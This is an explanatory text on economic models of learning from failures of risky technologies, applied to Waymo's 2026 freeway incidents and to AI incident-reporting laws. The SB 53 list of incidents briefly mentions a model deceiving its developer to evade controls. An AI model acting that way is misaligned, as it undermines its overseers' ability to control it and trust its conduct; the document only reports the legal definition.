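A second user is worth 0.10 to the first if use is hidden and 0.35 if it is visible. The difference comes mostly from delay. With visible use, the pair begins with a total of 0.87 units of risky use and reaches full use after about 0.16 units of time. With hidden use, their total at the start averages 0.18, much less than one person using the option alone, and it can take 1.13 units of time for both to start.

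Bonatti and Hörner also stress that poor coordination raises expected cost, which is lower when two users start together than when they start at different times. The difference is small in this example. If the pair kept the same probabilities for each starting time but always started together, their expected cost would be 1.78 instead of 1.80.

Hidden use also removes the encouragement effect. Other users can't see a pioneer's failure-free test, so it can't lead them to join, and the pioneer is in the same position as a lone user. Nobody therefore starts at a belief above 0.40, the lone user's cutoff. At a belief of 0.42, two users would each expect to pay 1.77 with visible use, but with hidden use they stay with the safe option forever and pay 2.

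This result holds only if the safe option produces no information. If a little news about the risky option arrives whatever the users do, a long enough period without failures brings the belief down to 0.40, where the random starts begin.

### Why more users bring no further gain

Each user gains from having more users when use is visible. With hidden use, the expected cost per user at a belief of 0.38 is 1.80 for any group of two or more users, and at a belief of 0.40 it is 2.00, the same as for a lone user.

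A short calculation shows why. Since starting at once is one of the times a user may pick, the user must be indifferent between starting now and waiting one more moment. Starting now adds an extra cost of 8p − 2 per unit of time. In return, the user may learn sooner that the option is bad. Let W be the expected cost of starting now. A good option costs nothing, so all of W comes from the bad case, in which the expected cost is W/p. A breakdown replaces W/p with 2, the cost of the safe option, and arrives at rate 1 if the option is bad. The gain is therefore p(W/p − 2), or W − 2p. Setting this equal to the extra cost gives

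W = 10p − 2,

which is 1.80 at a belief of 0.38. The number of users does not appear in the formula.

The number of users changes how long they wait. With ten users, each starts at once with a probability of only 1%, and some may wait until time 1.72. So at first the ten learn more slowly as a group than a pair would. Once all ten have started, they learn much faster, and the two effects cancel exactly.

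The formula applies only when users have a reason to wait. At a belief of 0.30, two users would both start immediately, at a cost of 1.20 each. A third user would lower this cost to 1.05 and a fourth to 1.00. A fifth would not lower it further, because with four or more users, each has a reason to wait for the others.

### Why visible use helps here but hurts with breakthroughs

Making use visible lowers the expected cost at any belief where users would otherwise pick random starting times, and at somewhat more pessimistic beliefs too. Users experiment too little, and visibility gives each of them an extra reason to experiment more, because a test without a failure makes everyone more optimistic and leads the others to increase their use. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe the same mechanism in reverse. When a user visibly cuts back, the others are more pessimistic than they would have been, so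 they cut back too, which automatically punishes the first user.

When news comes as breakthroughs, the mechanism works in reverse. If users see someone test without success, everyone becomes more pessimistic and the others reduce their use. A user who is seen choosing the safe option keeps the others more optimistic and gets more information from them later, which makes free-riding more attractive.

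According to Bonatti and Hörner, users in the breakthrough model with hidden use all take the risk fully until the belief reaches the lone user's cutoff, and then stop. Visible use leads to the same total experimentation, but it takes longer. In the gains version of the running example, where two users believe the option is bad with probability 0.80, each expects to earn 2.25 with hidden use, compared with 2.15 in the symmetric equilibrium with visible use.

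Bonatti and Hörner (2011) reached a similar conclusion in *Collaborating* about joint projects, in which one person's success benefits the whole team. They found that deadlines help against free-riding, but better monitoring of each member's effort does not necessarily do so. Hiding outcomes instead of use has a different effect. In the breakthrough game that Renault and colleagues analysed in December 2025, equilibria without random choices involve at least as much experimentation as a planner would want, and at most twice as much.

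For breakdowns, a record of use is useful even alongside a record of failures, because it helps users interpret a period without failures and lets a pioneer's test influence other users. Bonatti and Hörner point to the US Food and Drug Administration's Unique Device Identification system, which provides information on outcomes and on how much hospitals use each medical device. They also mention regulations that encourage oil companies to share what they put into their wells.

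In the model, such a record must be reliable because users have a reason to exaggerate their use. If B believes that A has been testing since the start, B will begin at 0.20, which is what a free-riding A wants.

### A mediator or mutual insurance

Where reliable records of use are hard to obtain, Bonatti and Hörner consider two other remedies.

A mediator, such as a trade association, could privately advise each user when to start. The advice need not be binding if each user finds it worth following, given what the others have likely been told. Bonatti and Hörner show that, for two users, the mediator can lower costs by making the starting times slightly more similar than they would be if chosen independently. They could not find the best scheme, but they argue that the mediator should tell a user to start only when the moment comes, because advance notice would make the advice harder to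 enforce. No advice could persuade anyone to start at a belief above 0.40.

*Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2015), an earlier version of the same paper, shows that the best mutual insurance agreement restores the planner's outcome whether or not users can see each other's use. Under this agreement, the other users partially compensate a user who has a breakdown.

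In the running example, the right compensation for two users is 2 out of each loss of 8. Suppose A is using a bad option and, with this compensation, expects to pay 4. If B has a breakdown, A learns to stop, and A's cost from then on falls from 4 to 2. This information saves A 2, which is the amount A pays B for it. B's choices therefore don't affect A's cost of starting immediately, which is always 4p, the same as the planner's cost. This cost is below 2 at any belief p under 0.50, and waiting would cost more, so both users start immediately.

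The compensation must be partial. If users split each loss equally, a user who tried the option alone would expect to lose only 3p and would start at beliefs up to 0.67. The other user would bear half the losses from a risk that the planner would reject.

Outside subsidies also encourage use, but Bonatti and Hörner note that subsidies do not solve the coordination problem. Insurance might lead real companies to take less care, because others would help pay for their accidents. The model cannot show this effect because its users have no influence over how often a bad option fails.

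### Evidence from the field

If users pick their starting times at random, similar companies should adopt the same technology at different times. Bonatti and Hörner cite several studies that find this pattern. In one, Skinner and Staiger compared how quickly US states adopted hybrid corn, tractors, computers and beta-blockers (a type of heart drug), and suggested that barriers to information might explain the differences.

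This evidence fits the model, but it also fits other explanations. Farms, companies and hospitals differ in their costs, skills and needs, any of which could make some adopt later than others. Adoption dates alone cannot show whether anybody chose one at random, what adopters believed at the time, or whether they knew how many others were already using the technology.

Bonatti and Hörner also cite Covert's *Experiential and Social Learning in Firms* (2015), which has much more detailed data. It follows all 82 companies that drilled in North Dakota's Bakken Shale between 2005 and 2012, and the 4,408 wells they fracked. Each company had to learn how much sand and water to pump into a well. Their choices captured about 20% of the possible profit in the early years and still only about 60% in 2012. Most gave more weight to results from their own wells than to those from competitors' wells. They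 also preferred choices whose profits were less uncertain, although experimentation requires trying choices with more uncertain profits.

But use was not hidden in North Dakota. Six months after a well was fracked, the state published what the company had put into it and how much oil came out. By 2012, the average well's operator could study 2,786 wells that other companies had fracked and 171 of its own. The companies were also choosing how to use a technology they had already adopted, not whether to adopt it. So Covert's findings are not evidence that hidden use scatters adoption dates. If anything, they suggest that publishing usage data may help less than the model predicts, because real companies may not give full weight to what others have learned.

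A more direct test would compare similar companies before and after their use of a risky technology became visible to one another. The model predicts that companies would then adopt the technology sooner and closer together in time, including some that would never have adopted it while use was hidden.

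## Why can more information about failures leave a large population no better off?

A record of who uses a technology helps a few companies because each can influence the others. A patient deciding whether to have a new kind of surgery has no such influence, and cannot undo the operation if it turns out to be unsafe. Frick and Ishii (2024), in *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners*, model such choices and find that once people are learning enough from one another's failures, making reports more frequent or the population larger slows adoption and leaves people no better off on average.

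### One-time choices in a crowd

In this model, the risky option is a new product of fixed but unknown quality. A very large number of people can each adopt it once and can't reverse the decision. Chances to adopt come at random, as when a patient finds a convenient week for an operation. Compared with the safe option, a good product is worth 1 and a bad one is worth −1, so adopting is worth 1 − 2p on average, where p is again the probability that the product is bad.

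Only bad products break down, so one public breakdown proves the product is bad and ends adoption. Breakdowns become public at rate λn, where n is the number of people adopting per unit of time and λ measures how likely each bad experience is to reach the public. News can also come from outside sources, such as a watchdog's tests, at rate ε.

Because adoption is irreversible, adopters cannot act on what they learn from their own experience, so nobody adopts at a belief above the myopic cutoff, which is 0.5 with these payoffs.

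Because the population is so large, one person's adoption hardly changes what the others believe. The encouragement effect therefore disappears, but free-riding remains.

### Why only some people adopt

Suppose 2 million people each get a chance to adopt about once a year and discount the future at a rate of 0.1 per year. A bad product produces one public breakdown per million adoptions on average, and there is no outside news. The initial belief is 0.40, so adopting immediately is worth 0.20.

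If everyone adopted at their first chance, a person who waited a month would have about a 6% chance of seeing a breakdown and avoiding a loss of 1. The delay itself would reduce their payoff by only about 0.002, so everyone would rather wait. But if everyone waited, no news would arrive and waiting would be pointless. In equilibrium, just enough people adopt to leave each person indifferent between adopting now and waiting a little longer.

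Waiting for a short time has one cost and one benefit:

- It delays a payoff worth 1 − 2p, which costs r(1 − 2p) per unit of time.
- It may reveal that the product is bad. This happens at the expected rate pλn and saves a loss of 1.

Setting the two equal gives the rate of adoption,

n = r(1 − 2p)/(λp).

(Outside news also gives people a reason to wait, so a lower n is enough to keep them indifferent. The reduction is ε/λ.) At a belief of 0.40, the cost of waiting is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and the benefit is 0.4n, so n is 0.05, or 50,000 people a year. About one in 40 of those who get a chance take it. At a belief of 0.20, n is 0.30, or 300,000 people a year.

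Adoption accelerates because people become more optimistic as time passes without a breakdown. They then lose more by waiting, so they will wait only if news arrives faster, which requires more people to adopt.

This phase of partial adoption ends when too few people are left for their adoptions to produce enough news to be worth waiting for. In the example, that happens after about 8.4 years without a breakdown, when the belief is 0.19 and 53% of the population has adopted. Everyone remaining then adopts at their first chance, so the rate of adoption jumps from about 340,000 to 930,000 people a year.

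### The saturation effect

Suppose a new reporting website makes bad experiences twice as likely to become public, so λ rises from 1 to 2. The rate of adoption in the formula then halves, to 25,000 people a year at a belief of 0.40 and 150,000 at 0.20. But each adopter is twice as informative, so news arrives at the same rate as before.

| Years without a breakdown | Belief, λ = 1 | Belief, λ = 2 | Adopted, λ = 1 | Adopted, λ = 2 |
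|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 14% | 7% |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 47% | 24% |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 75% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 91% | 64% |

For the first 8.4 years, people learn equally fast under both reporting systems. They then learn more slowly under the better system, because partial adoption lasts about a year longer. After about 9.5 years, they learn faster under it.

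People's expected payoff at the start is 0.20 in both cases, because everyone is then indifferent between adopting and waiting, and adopting immediately is worth 0.20 regardless of what they might learn later. Frick and Ishii call this the saturation effect, and prove that it also holds if the population grows instead of the reporting rate, because only the product λN matters, where N is the population size.

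A small amount of reporting helps. With no reports, everyone in the example adopts at their first chance, which comes after a year on average, and the expected payoff is 0.18. The payoff rises to 0.20 once a bad product produces about 0.05 public breakdowns per million adoptions, and stays there however many more are reported.

Extra users brought no gain under hidden use for a similar reason. A planner who could tell people when to adopt would do much better, because with frequent enough reports a small group could test the product almost immediately, and the expected payoff would approach 0.55.

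More information changes who gains and who loses, even when average welfare stays the same. If the product is bad, an average of about 865,000 people adopt it before the first breakdown becomes public when λ is 1, compared with 490,000 when λ is 2. If the product is good, people wait longer for its benefits when λ is 2. The two effects cancel exactly when each person weighs their own losses against their own delays. A regulator who cared more about injuries than about delay would still have a reason to improve reporting.

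### When more reports help, and when they hurt

The saturation effect requires partial adoption, which occurs only under certain conditions:

- People must look ahead. Myopic people adopt at their first chance whenever the belief is below 0.5, so extra reports can only help them.
- They must be neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. In the example, people adopt at their first chance at any belief below about 0.08, and nobody ever adopts at beliefs of 0.5 or above.
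- There must be enough people and enough reports. If λN is below about 0.11 in the example, everyone adopts at their first chance and more reports would raise the expected payoff.

If bad news can also come from outside sources, pessimistic people can still begin to adopt, because its absence gradually reassures them. Unlike reports from adopters, outside news also raises the expected payoff during partial adoption. If a watchdog's tests would expose a bad product at a rate of 0.1 per year, nobody in the example adopts until 2.9 years have passed without bad news and the belief that the product is bad has fallen to 0.33. The expected payoff at the start rises from 0.20 to 0.225, because people learn something without anyone taking the risk.

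More reports from adopters can do harm if people differ. Frick and Ishii add one unusually impatient person to the population. This person adopts at the first chance, because the others are indifferent and this person dislikes waiting more than they do. When λ doubles, learning is slower after year 8.4 but faster after year 9.5. The impatient person gives more weight to the earlier loss and so is worse off, while the others are no better off.

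In the example, this harm is negligible, because only about 0.02% of people go 8.4 years without a chance to adopt. It would matter more where people rarely get that chance.

### The shape of adoption

In the model, if no breakdown occurs, the share of people who have adopted follows an S-shaped curve. Growth accelerates during partial adoption, then slows once everyone is adopting at their first chance, because fewer people are left to adopt. Frick and Ishii obtain the same accelerating phase if adopters keep producing reports after they adopt, as owners of a durable product might.

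When news arrives as breakthroughs, the adoption curve is concave, with the fastest growth at the start. People adopt only if they already expect the product to be worth it, and a breakthrough would just confirm that choice. They gain nothing by waiting for one, so there is no partial adoption. Everyone adopts at their first chance until people become too pessimistic about the product, and then adoption stops.

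Suppose that a good product in the example produces one public breakthrough per million adoptions and a bad one produces no news. People then adopt at their first chance, but this lasts less than three months. If there is no breakthrough by then, the belief that the product is bad has risen from 0.40 to 0.50, and adoption stops at 20% of the population. This happens to two out of three good products. With breakdowns, everyone eventually adopts a good product, but only after years of delay.

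More frequent reports of breakthroughs speed up learning at all times. Frick and Ishii show that this makes people better off as long as some news also arrives from outside. Without outside news, as in this example, people stop adopting when they expect neither gain nor loss from it, so faster learning does not change their expected payoff.

The shapes of real adoption curves are only weak evidence for the model. Frick and Ishii cite S-shaped curves for bariatric surgery, where safety is a serious concern, and concave ones for movies, books and games. But S-shaped curves also appear if people copy one another or differ in how much they value the product. Baudry and Civel's *The Fate of Inventions* (2018) derives S-shaped curves from strategic delay with unreliable news, in a model where teething troubles can end an invention's spread.

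A sharper prediction is that a smaller fraction of people will adopt early in larger communities. Frick and Ishii cite two studies of farmers consistent with this. In Mozambique, Bandiera and Rasul found that farmers with many adopters in their network may be less likely to adopt a new crop at first. In India, Munshi found that rice growers were more likely to try a new crop than wheat growers, who could learn more easily from their neighbours because their plots were more alike.

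Both findings suggest that farmers free-ride on one another's experience, but neither shows that they were waiting for news of failures in particular, or that better information left them no better off. *Can Communication Decrease Strategic Delay in Innovation Adoption* (2022) examines whether people delay less if they can communicate, which bears on free-riding but does not test the saturation effect. A direct test would compare similar communities before and after reports of failures became more frequent. The model predicts that adoption would be slower at first and that people's beliefs would improve at the same rate.

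### Publish failures at once and hold back successes

If more reports do not help, a public authority might do better by changing when it releases them. In *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, Knoepfle and Salmi (2024) study an authority that sees all the evidence adopters produce and wants to maximise their total expected payoff. It announces a publication policy in advance and keeps to it, and it can delay or withhold evidence but can't invent any.

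In Knoepfle and Salmi's model, as in Frick and Ishii's, people adopt once and for all, but they can do so at any moment and they differ in patience. Evidence can be a conclusive failure or a conclusive success. Knoepfle and Salmi prove that the best policy is to publish failures immediately and hold successes back until a fixed later date.

People who are considering adoption already expect the product to be worth it, so news of a failure changes whether they adopt, while news of a success usually affects only the timing.

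Suppose an impatient group of 980,000 people has a discount rate of 0.1, and a more patient group has a rate of 0.05. The belief is again 0.40. On average, a bad product produces one conclusive failure per million adoptions, and a good product produces one conclusive success per million.

If the authority publishes everything immediately, a lack of news is equally likely for good and bad products, so the belief stays at 0.40 until news arrives. The impatient group goes first, at 50,000 people a year, and takes almost 20 years to finish.

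If the authority withholds reports of successes, hearing of none is no longer bad news. As time passes without a failure, people think the product is less likely to be bad, so they lose more by waiting and adopt faster. The impatient group finishes adopting in 8.1 years, so a bad product is likely to be exposed much sooner.

Holding back successes delays people who would have adopted immediately after hearing of one. For the impatient group, the harm from this delay cancels the benefits, and each member's expected payoff is 0.20 under either policy. Members of the patient group care less about delay and more about avoiding a bad product, so their expected payoff rises from 0.286 to 0.300. Knoepfle and Salmi show that this pattern is general. Compared with publishing everything immediately, the best policy makes nobody worse off and benefits those who adopt later.

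The gain in this example is only about 5%. It also depends on people trusting that the authority is deliberately silent about successes and is not hiding failures as well.

Sometimes successes are so much more frequent than failures that many people should never adopt without news of a success. The authority must then publish any successes eventually, but late enough that the first adopters don't wait for the announcement. Suppose a million people with a discount rate of 0.1 are to adopt first, a good product produces two successes per million adoptions, and failures are extremely rare. Adopting now is worth 0.20, and knowing whether a success had occurred would be worth 0.52. The authority must therefore wait at least 9.5 years, by which time discounting has reduced 0.52 to 0.20.

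Knoepfle and Salmi compare this policy to clinical trials that publish their results on a date fixed in advance but must report serious adverse effects immediately. They also cite the European Union's rules for clinical trials, which require researchers to stop a trial when the risk becomes unacceptable. In their model, such rules do not conflict with the aim of speeding up adoption.

### Why not hold back failures too?

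Hiding failures would also speed up adoption. If the authority never published anything, everyone would adopt immediately, but nobody would learn from the others' experience. The question is whether the authority could hold failures back for a while and then publish more of them than would otherwise have come to light.

Knoepfle and Salmi prove that more information about failures cannot make a large population better off. In the example where the authority holds back news of successes, about 980,000 people adopt in the first 8.1 years if there is no failure. Someone who waits until then to see whether a failure occurs has an expected payoff of 0.45, or 0.20 after discounting, which equals the value of adopting immediately. If the authority promised to publish the evidence from 1.2 million adoptions by that date, waiting would be worth 0.21, so people would wait instead of adopting and the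 evidence would not be produced.

The same limit explains the saturation effect. How much people can learn about failures by a given date depends on their belief and their patience, not on the reporting rate. A better reporting system can't raise the limit, because people respond to it by adopting more slowly.

Holding back successes can increase the payoff because it makes people more optimistic when there is no news, and so more willing to adopt. This is consistent with Frick and Ishii, who assume that all news in a breakdown market comes from failures and that everyone is equally patient. When only failures produce news, the best policy is to publish them immediately, which already happens in their model. If everyone is equally patient, Knoepfle and Salmi find that no publication policy changes the total expected payoff, because everyone's expected payoff equals the first adopter's.

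Knoepfle and Salmi's result about failures also holds if people differ in how much they value the product, or become able to adopt it at different times. They revised the paper in November 2025, and its abstract still describes the same policy.

### Vague warnings

The conclusion can change if the authority is free to send vague messages. Chen, Eraslan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Feedback Dynamics Against Free-Riding in Collective Experimentation*, study a government that alone observes the side effects of a new vaccine. In a version revised in September 2025, they find that the government should sometimes advise against the vaccine even when it has seen no bad news, and then never reverse that advice.

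They illustrate this with two periods and two equally large groups, who do not discount the future. One group values a good vaccine at 0.6 and the other at 0.3, a bad one is worth 1 less to everybody, and the belief is 0.40. If the first group gets vaccinated in the first period, a bad vaccine has a 50% chance of being discovered.

If the government publishes everything, members of the first group expect a payoff of 0.28 from waiting and 0.20 from getting vaccinated immediately. They all wait, so nobody learns anything and the second group never gets vaccinated.

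Suppose the government instead issues a warning whenever it has seen bad news, and also in 29% of the cases when it hasn't. A warning then raises the belief only to 0.60, which is not enough to make the first group regret getting vaccinated. They therefore gain nothing by waiting and get vaccinated immediately. When there is no warning, the belief falls to 0.25, and the second group gets vaccinated too. Its members gain about 0.03 on average, and the first group loses nothing.

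The two teams disagree about why their conclusions differ. Knoepfle and Salmi attribute the value of false warnings to the adoption deadline in Chen and colleagues' model. They argue that without a deadline, the harm from ending adoption early outweighs the benefit of faster learning. Chen and colleagues stress that people in their model differ in how much they value the product, not in how patient they are.

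A real government would also find it hard to keep its warnings vague. Once the first group has been vaccinated, the government could help the second group by admitting that a warning was false. If people expected this, the first group would go back to waiting.

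## How well do the models fit incidents with deployed AI systems?

In the breakdown models, users notice every failure, trace it to the risky option and learn of one another's failures at once. Each user bears the loss from their own failures, the technology never changes, and everyone can stop immediately. Driverless cars are a good test of these assumptions. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, took its cars off freeways twice in 2026 after they drove into construction zones.

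### Waymo's two freeway pauses

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of driving on freeways without passengers. On April 11 and 19, 2026, its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reported these events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo restricted freeway driving, and by June 29 it had updated the software on all 3,871 affected cars. The report gives June 25 as the start of the return to freeways, while Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, gives late July.

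The update did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. On November 6, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market, including those outside the DMV's authority.

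On November 30, Rivers reported two recalls, each covering all 4,488 cars in the fleet. Waymo had already fixed one fault, a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Its only remedy for the other, which involved closed lanes, was to keep the cars off freeways.

Nobody concluded that the technology as a whole was bad. Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets. In 270 million driverless miles through June, the company counted 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and it says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV will lift its restriction if Waymo shows that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

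Waymo's pause resembles the version of the model in which good options sometimes fail too, except that in the model, a user who stops never returns. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect evidence at lower risk and the pause can end.

### What happens when people miss failures?

Waymo owns every affected car and can review what each one did, so it is unusually well placed to notice failures. Even so, it filed its recall report on July 2, almost twelve weeks after the first incident listed in it.

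Many AI failures are hard to see. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might harm students' learning. Such harm would appear slowly, and a school would struggle to distinguish it from other causes of poor results.

To see the harm from missed failures in the running example, suppose a bad option still breaks down at rate 1 and each breakdown still causes a loss of 8, but a lone user traces only some of these losses to the option.

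| Share of failures traced to the option | Lone user's cutoff | Belief after one quiet unit of time, starting at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| One in ten | 0.27 | 0.38 |

A user who traces fewer failures takes longer to stop using a bad option, so trying it is worth less and the cutoff falls towards 0.25. A period with no traced failures is also weaker evidence that the option is good. After such a period, a user who traces one failure in ten but believes they trace all of them would put the chance that the option is bad at 0.20, when it is really 0.38.

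### Can a changing technology keep its record?

In the model, quality is fixed, so every failure-free hour counts as evidence forever. But Waymo changes its software frequently. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions.

A repaired system is a new option of unknown quality, and if the repair fails, users also learn about the developer's skill. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be skilled, with repairs that work 80% of the time, or unskilled, with repairs that work 20% of the time. The first repaired version then has a 0.50 chance of being bad. If it fails, the developer is probably unskilled, and the chance that the second version is bad rises to 0.68. Two users acting together would be just willing to try the first version but should refuse the second. The DMV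 reasoned similarly when it cited the incursions that continued after Waymo's earlier fixes.

The model also assumes that all users share one technology. Waymo is the only operator of its system, so no other company can free-ride on its tests by running identical cars. Rivals learn from its failures only as far as their own systems resemble Waymo's. Companies that build products on the same language model fit the assumption better, since a flaw in that model is likely to affect all of them.

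### What must AI developers report?

Two laws require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report incidents. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident:

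- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

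Only the last can count before anyone is hurt.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents are those that have led to harm such as death, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. A separate reporting duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select staff. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, so this duty covers few systems until then.

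Neither law requires developers to state in their incident reports how much people were using the AI model. Without that figure, a regulator who receives no reports cannot tell a safe model from one that few people use. Users face the same difficulty, as in the breakdown model with hidden use.

The reports are also mostly confidential. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law and provides for anonymised annual summaries from 2027. If developers in the running example saw only their own failures, each would be in the same position as a lone user. At a belief of 0.40, each would have an expected loss of 2.00, compared with 1.65 if they could see one another's failures and use. Confidentiality may make developers more willing to report, but it prevents most of the learning they could get from one another.

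Driverless cars have better usage data. Waymo publishes its total mileage, and Sierra Daily News reports that updated California rules require operators to report a broader range of data. But Waymo's July recall report lists the closed-lane events without the number of freeway miles, so readers cannot calculate how many events occurred per freeway mile.

### When bystanders share the loss

When a Waymo car enters a construction zone, the workers there are most at risk. In the breakdown model, by contrast, the user bears the whole loss, so users always experiment too little.

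Suppose each breakdown in the running example causes a loss of 8 to the user and another 8 to bystanders. A planner who counts everyone's losses uses 16 in the earlier cost formula, and the efficient cutoff for two users falls from 0.50 to 0.30. The users ignore the bystanders' losses, so they still start at beliefs up to 0.456.

The pair now experiments too much. At a belief of 0.40, each user expects to lose 1.65 and prefers to take part. Bystanders expect to lose about 0.95 for each user, so the total expected loss per user is 2.60, compared with 2 if nobody had started.

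Adding more users changes this result:

| Users | Efficient cutoff, no harm to bystanders | Efficient cutoff, bystanders lose 8 | Users start below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.51 |

Everyone stops after the first breakdown, so bystanders lose at most 8 regardless of the number of users, while the benefits of a good option grow with that number. In a group of ten, free-riding therefore outweighs the harm to bystanders, and the group again experiments too little. This result, like the planner's high cutoffs for large groups, depends on everyone stopping promptly.

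If users had to pay for the harm they do to bystanders, they would take that harm into account, but they would again leave the testing to each other. Two users who each face the full loss of 16 would use the option fully only up to a belief of 0.18 and would not start above 0.26, although the efficient cutoff is 0.30. Liability would have to be combined with something that rewards users for the information they produce, such as the mutual insurance described earlier.

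Acemoglu and Lensman find a similar excess in a model of a whole economy, where firms adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors can also adopt it in the wrong order. They suggest that AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so the most dangerous use could come early. A tax equal to the expected harm a firm does not bear would correct this, but it would have to differ between sectors. A uniform tax delays adoption without changing its order, while banning the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen far enough can change the order.

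### Does news of harm come with use or with time?

Acemoglu and Lensman's main result, that society should adopt a transformative technology slowly, rests on an assumption that differs from the breakdown model's. In their model, if the technology is going to lead to a disaster, the disaster arrives at a constant rate, however many sectors of the economy have adopted it. While no disaster happens, the belief that one is coming falls at the rate λp(1 − p), as it would in the breakdown model if one user were always testing. Waiting therefore produces as much information as using the technology.

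If the disaster happens, each sector using the technology has some chance of being unable to switch back. Before then, a planner should adopt the technology in a sector if the immediate gain is greater than the expected loss from getting stuck. If every sector could always switch back, the planner would have no reason to wait, because in this model the damage begins only with the disaster.

Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology then get stuck with it. Output grows by 2% a year with the old technology. If the new one raises this to 2.6%, their formula implies that no sector should adopt it for about 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40. If growth rises to 3.8%, adoption should begin after about 9 years but take almost 60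 to finish. Full adoption takes longer in the second case because the more productive technology would do more damage in a disaster, and because a delay matters less to the long-run total when growth is faster.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that harm is discovered only through use. Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning". The model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of society that adopts it.

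Let b be the benefit of adoption per period, d the damage if AI is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. If society can reverse its decision, full adoption in the first period is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

This payoff is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (The January 2024 version prints a minus sign in the denominator, but deriving the cutoff from the payoff gives a plus.) With the running example's costs, b is 2 and d is 8, so the cutoff without learning is 0.25. With a δ of 0.9, the cutoff rises to 0.39, and everyone should adopt at once if μ is below that.

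The case for fast adoption is weaker if adoption is permanent. With the same numbers and Gans's payoffs, full adoption in the first period is best only up to a probability of 0.15. At 0.25, it is best for society to start at half scale, and above about 0.29, it is best not to start.

| Model | Source of news about harm | Best pace |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time | Slow at first, then accelerating |
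| Gans, reversible adoption | Use | Everyone at once, or not at all |
| Gans, permanent adoption | Use | Partial at first if the risk is moderate |
| Breakdown model, planner | Use | Everyone at once, or not at all |

The disagreement about pace is largely about evidence. Waymo's closed-lane problem fits Gans's assumption better, because it led to a recall only after the cars had begun to carry passengers on freeways, despite years of earlier freeway driving. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their own assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, and they leave learning from early adoption to future work. The answer probably differs from one kind of harm to another. Security researchers can find out before a model is released that it helps people write malicious code, while the effect of chatbots on schoolchildren depends on how millions of children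 use them.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines the two sources of news. People learn about the technology by using it, which is risky because use is irreversible, and by waiting, which they dislike because they are impatient. The paper argues for speed limits that adapt over time, which perform well regardless of a firm's preferences and how it learns. It also describes the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments as premature in hindsight, since people had learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which had not caused significant harm.

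A regulator may not know how a company learns, and the company may have little reason to be honest about it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) looks for rules that give the best guaranteed result however the company learns. Its solution corresponds to a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try a new technology under supervision. Such rules keep the company sensitive to bad news. If the company becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too.

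### When nobody can stop

Waymo could stop quickly because it controls its cars, but a company that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that schools could undo the spread of chatbots.

A user who can never stop cannot act on what they learn from failures, so the cutoff in the running example falls back to 0.25. The next table adds the case where half of the users get stuck after the first breakdown, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example. A stuck user loses 8 per unit of time from then on.

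| Users, all starting at once | Everyone can stop | Half get stuck | Nobody can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The large group loses most, because its members can no longer all switch to the safe option after a single loss.

A group whose members cannot stop once they start can still learn if they start at different times. Suppose a hundred such users have a belief of 0.40. If all of them start at once, each has an expected loss of 3.20. If ten start first and the other ninety join after about 0.31 units of time, but only if nothing has failed, the average expected loss falls to 1.40, which is less than the loss of 2 from staying safe.

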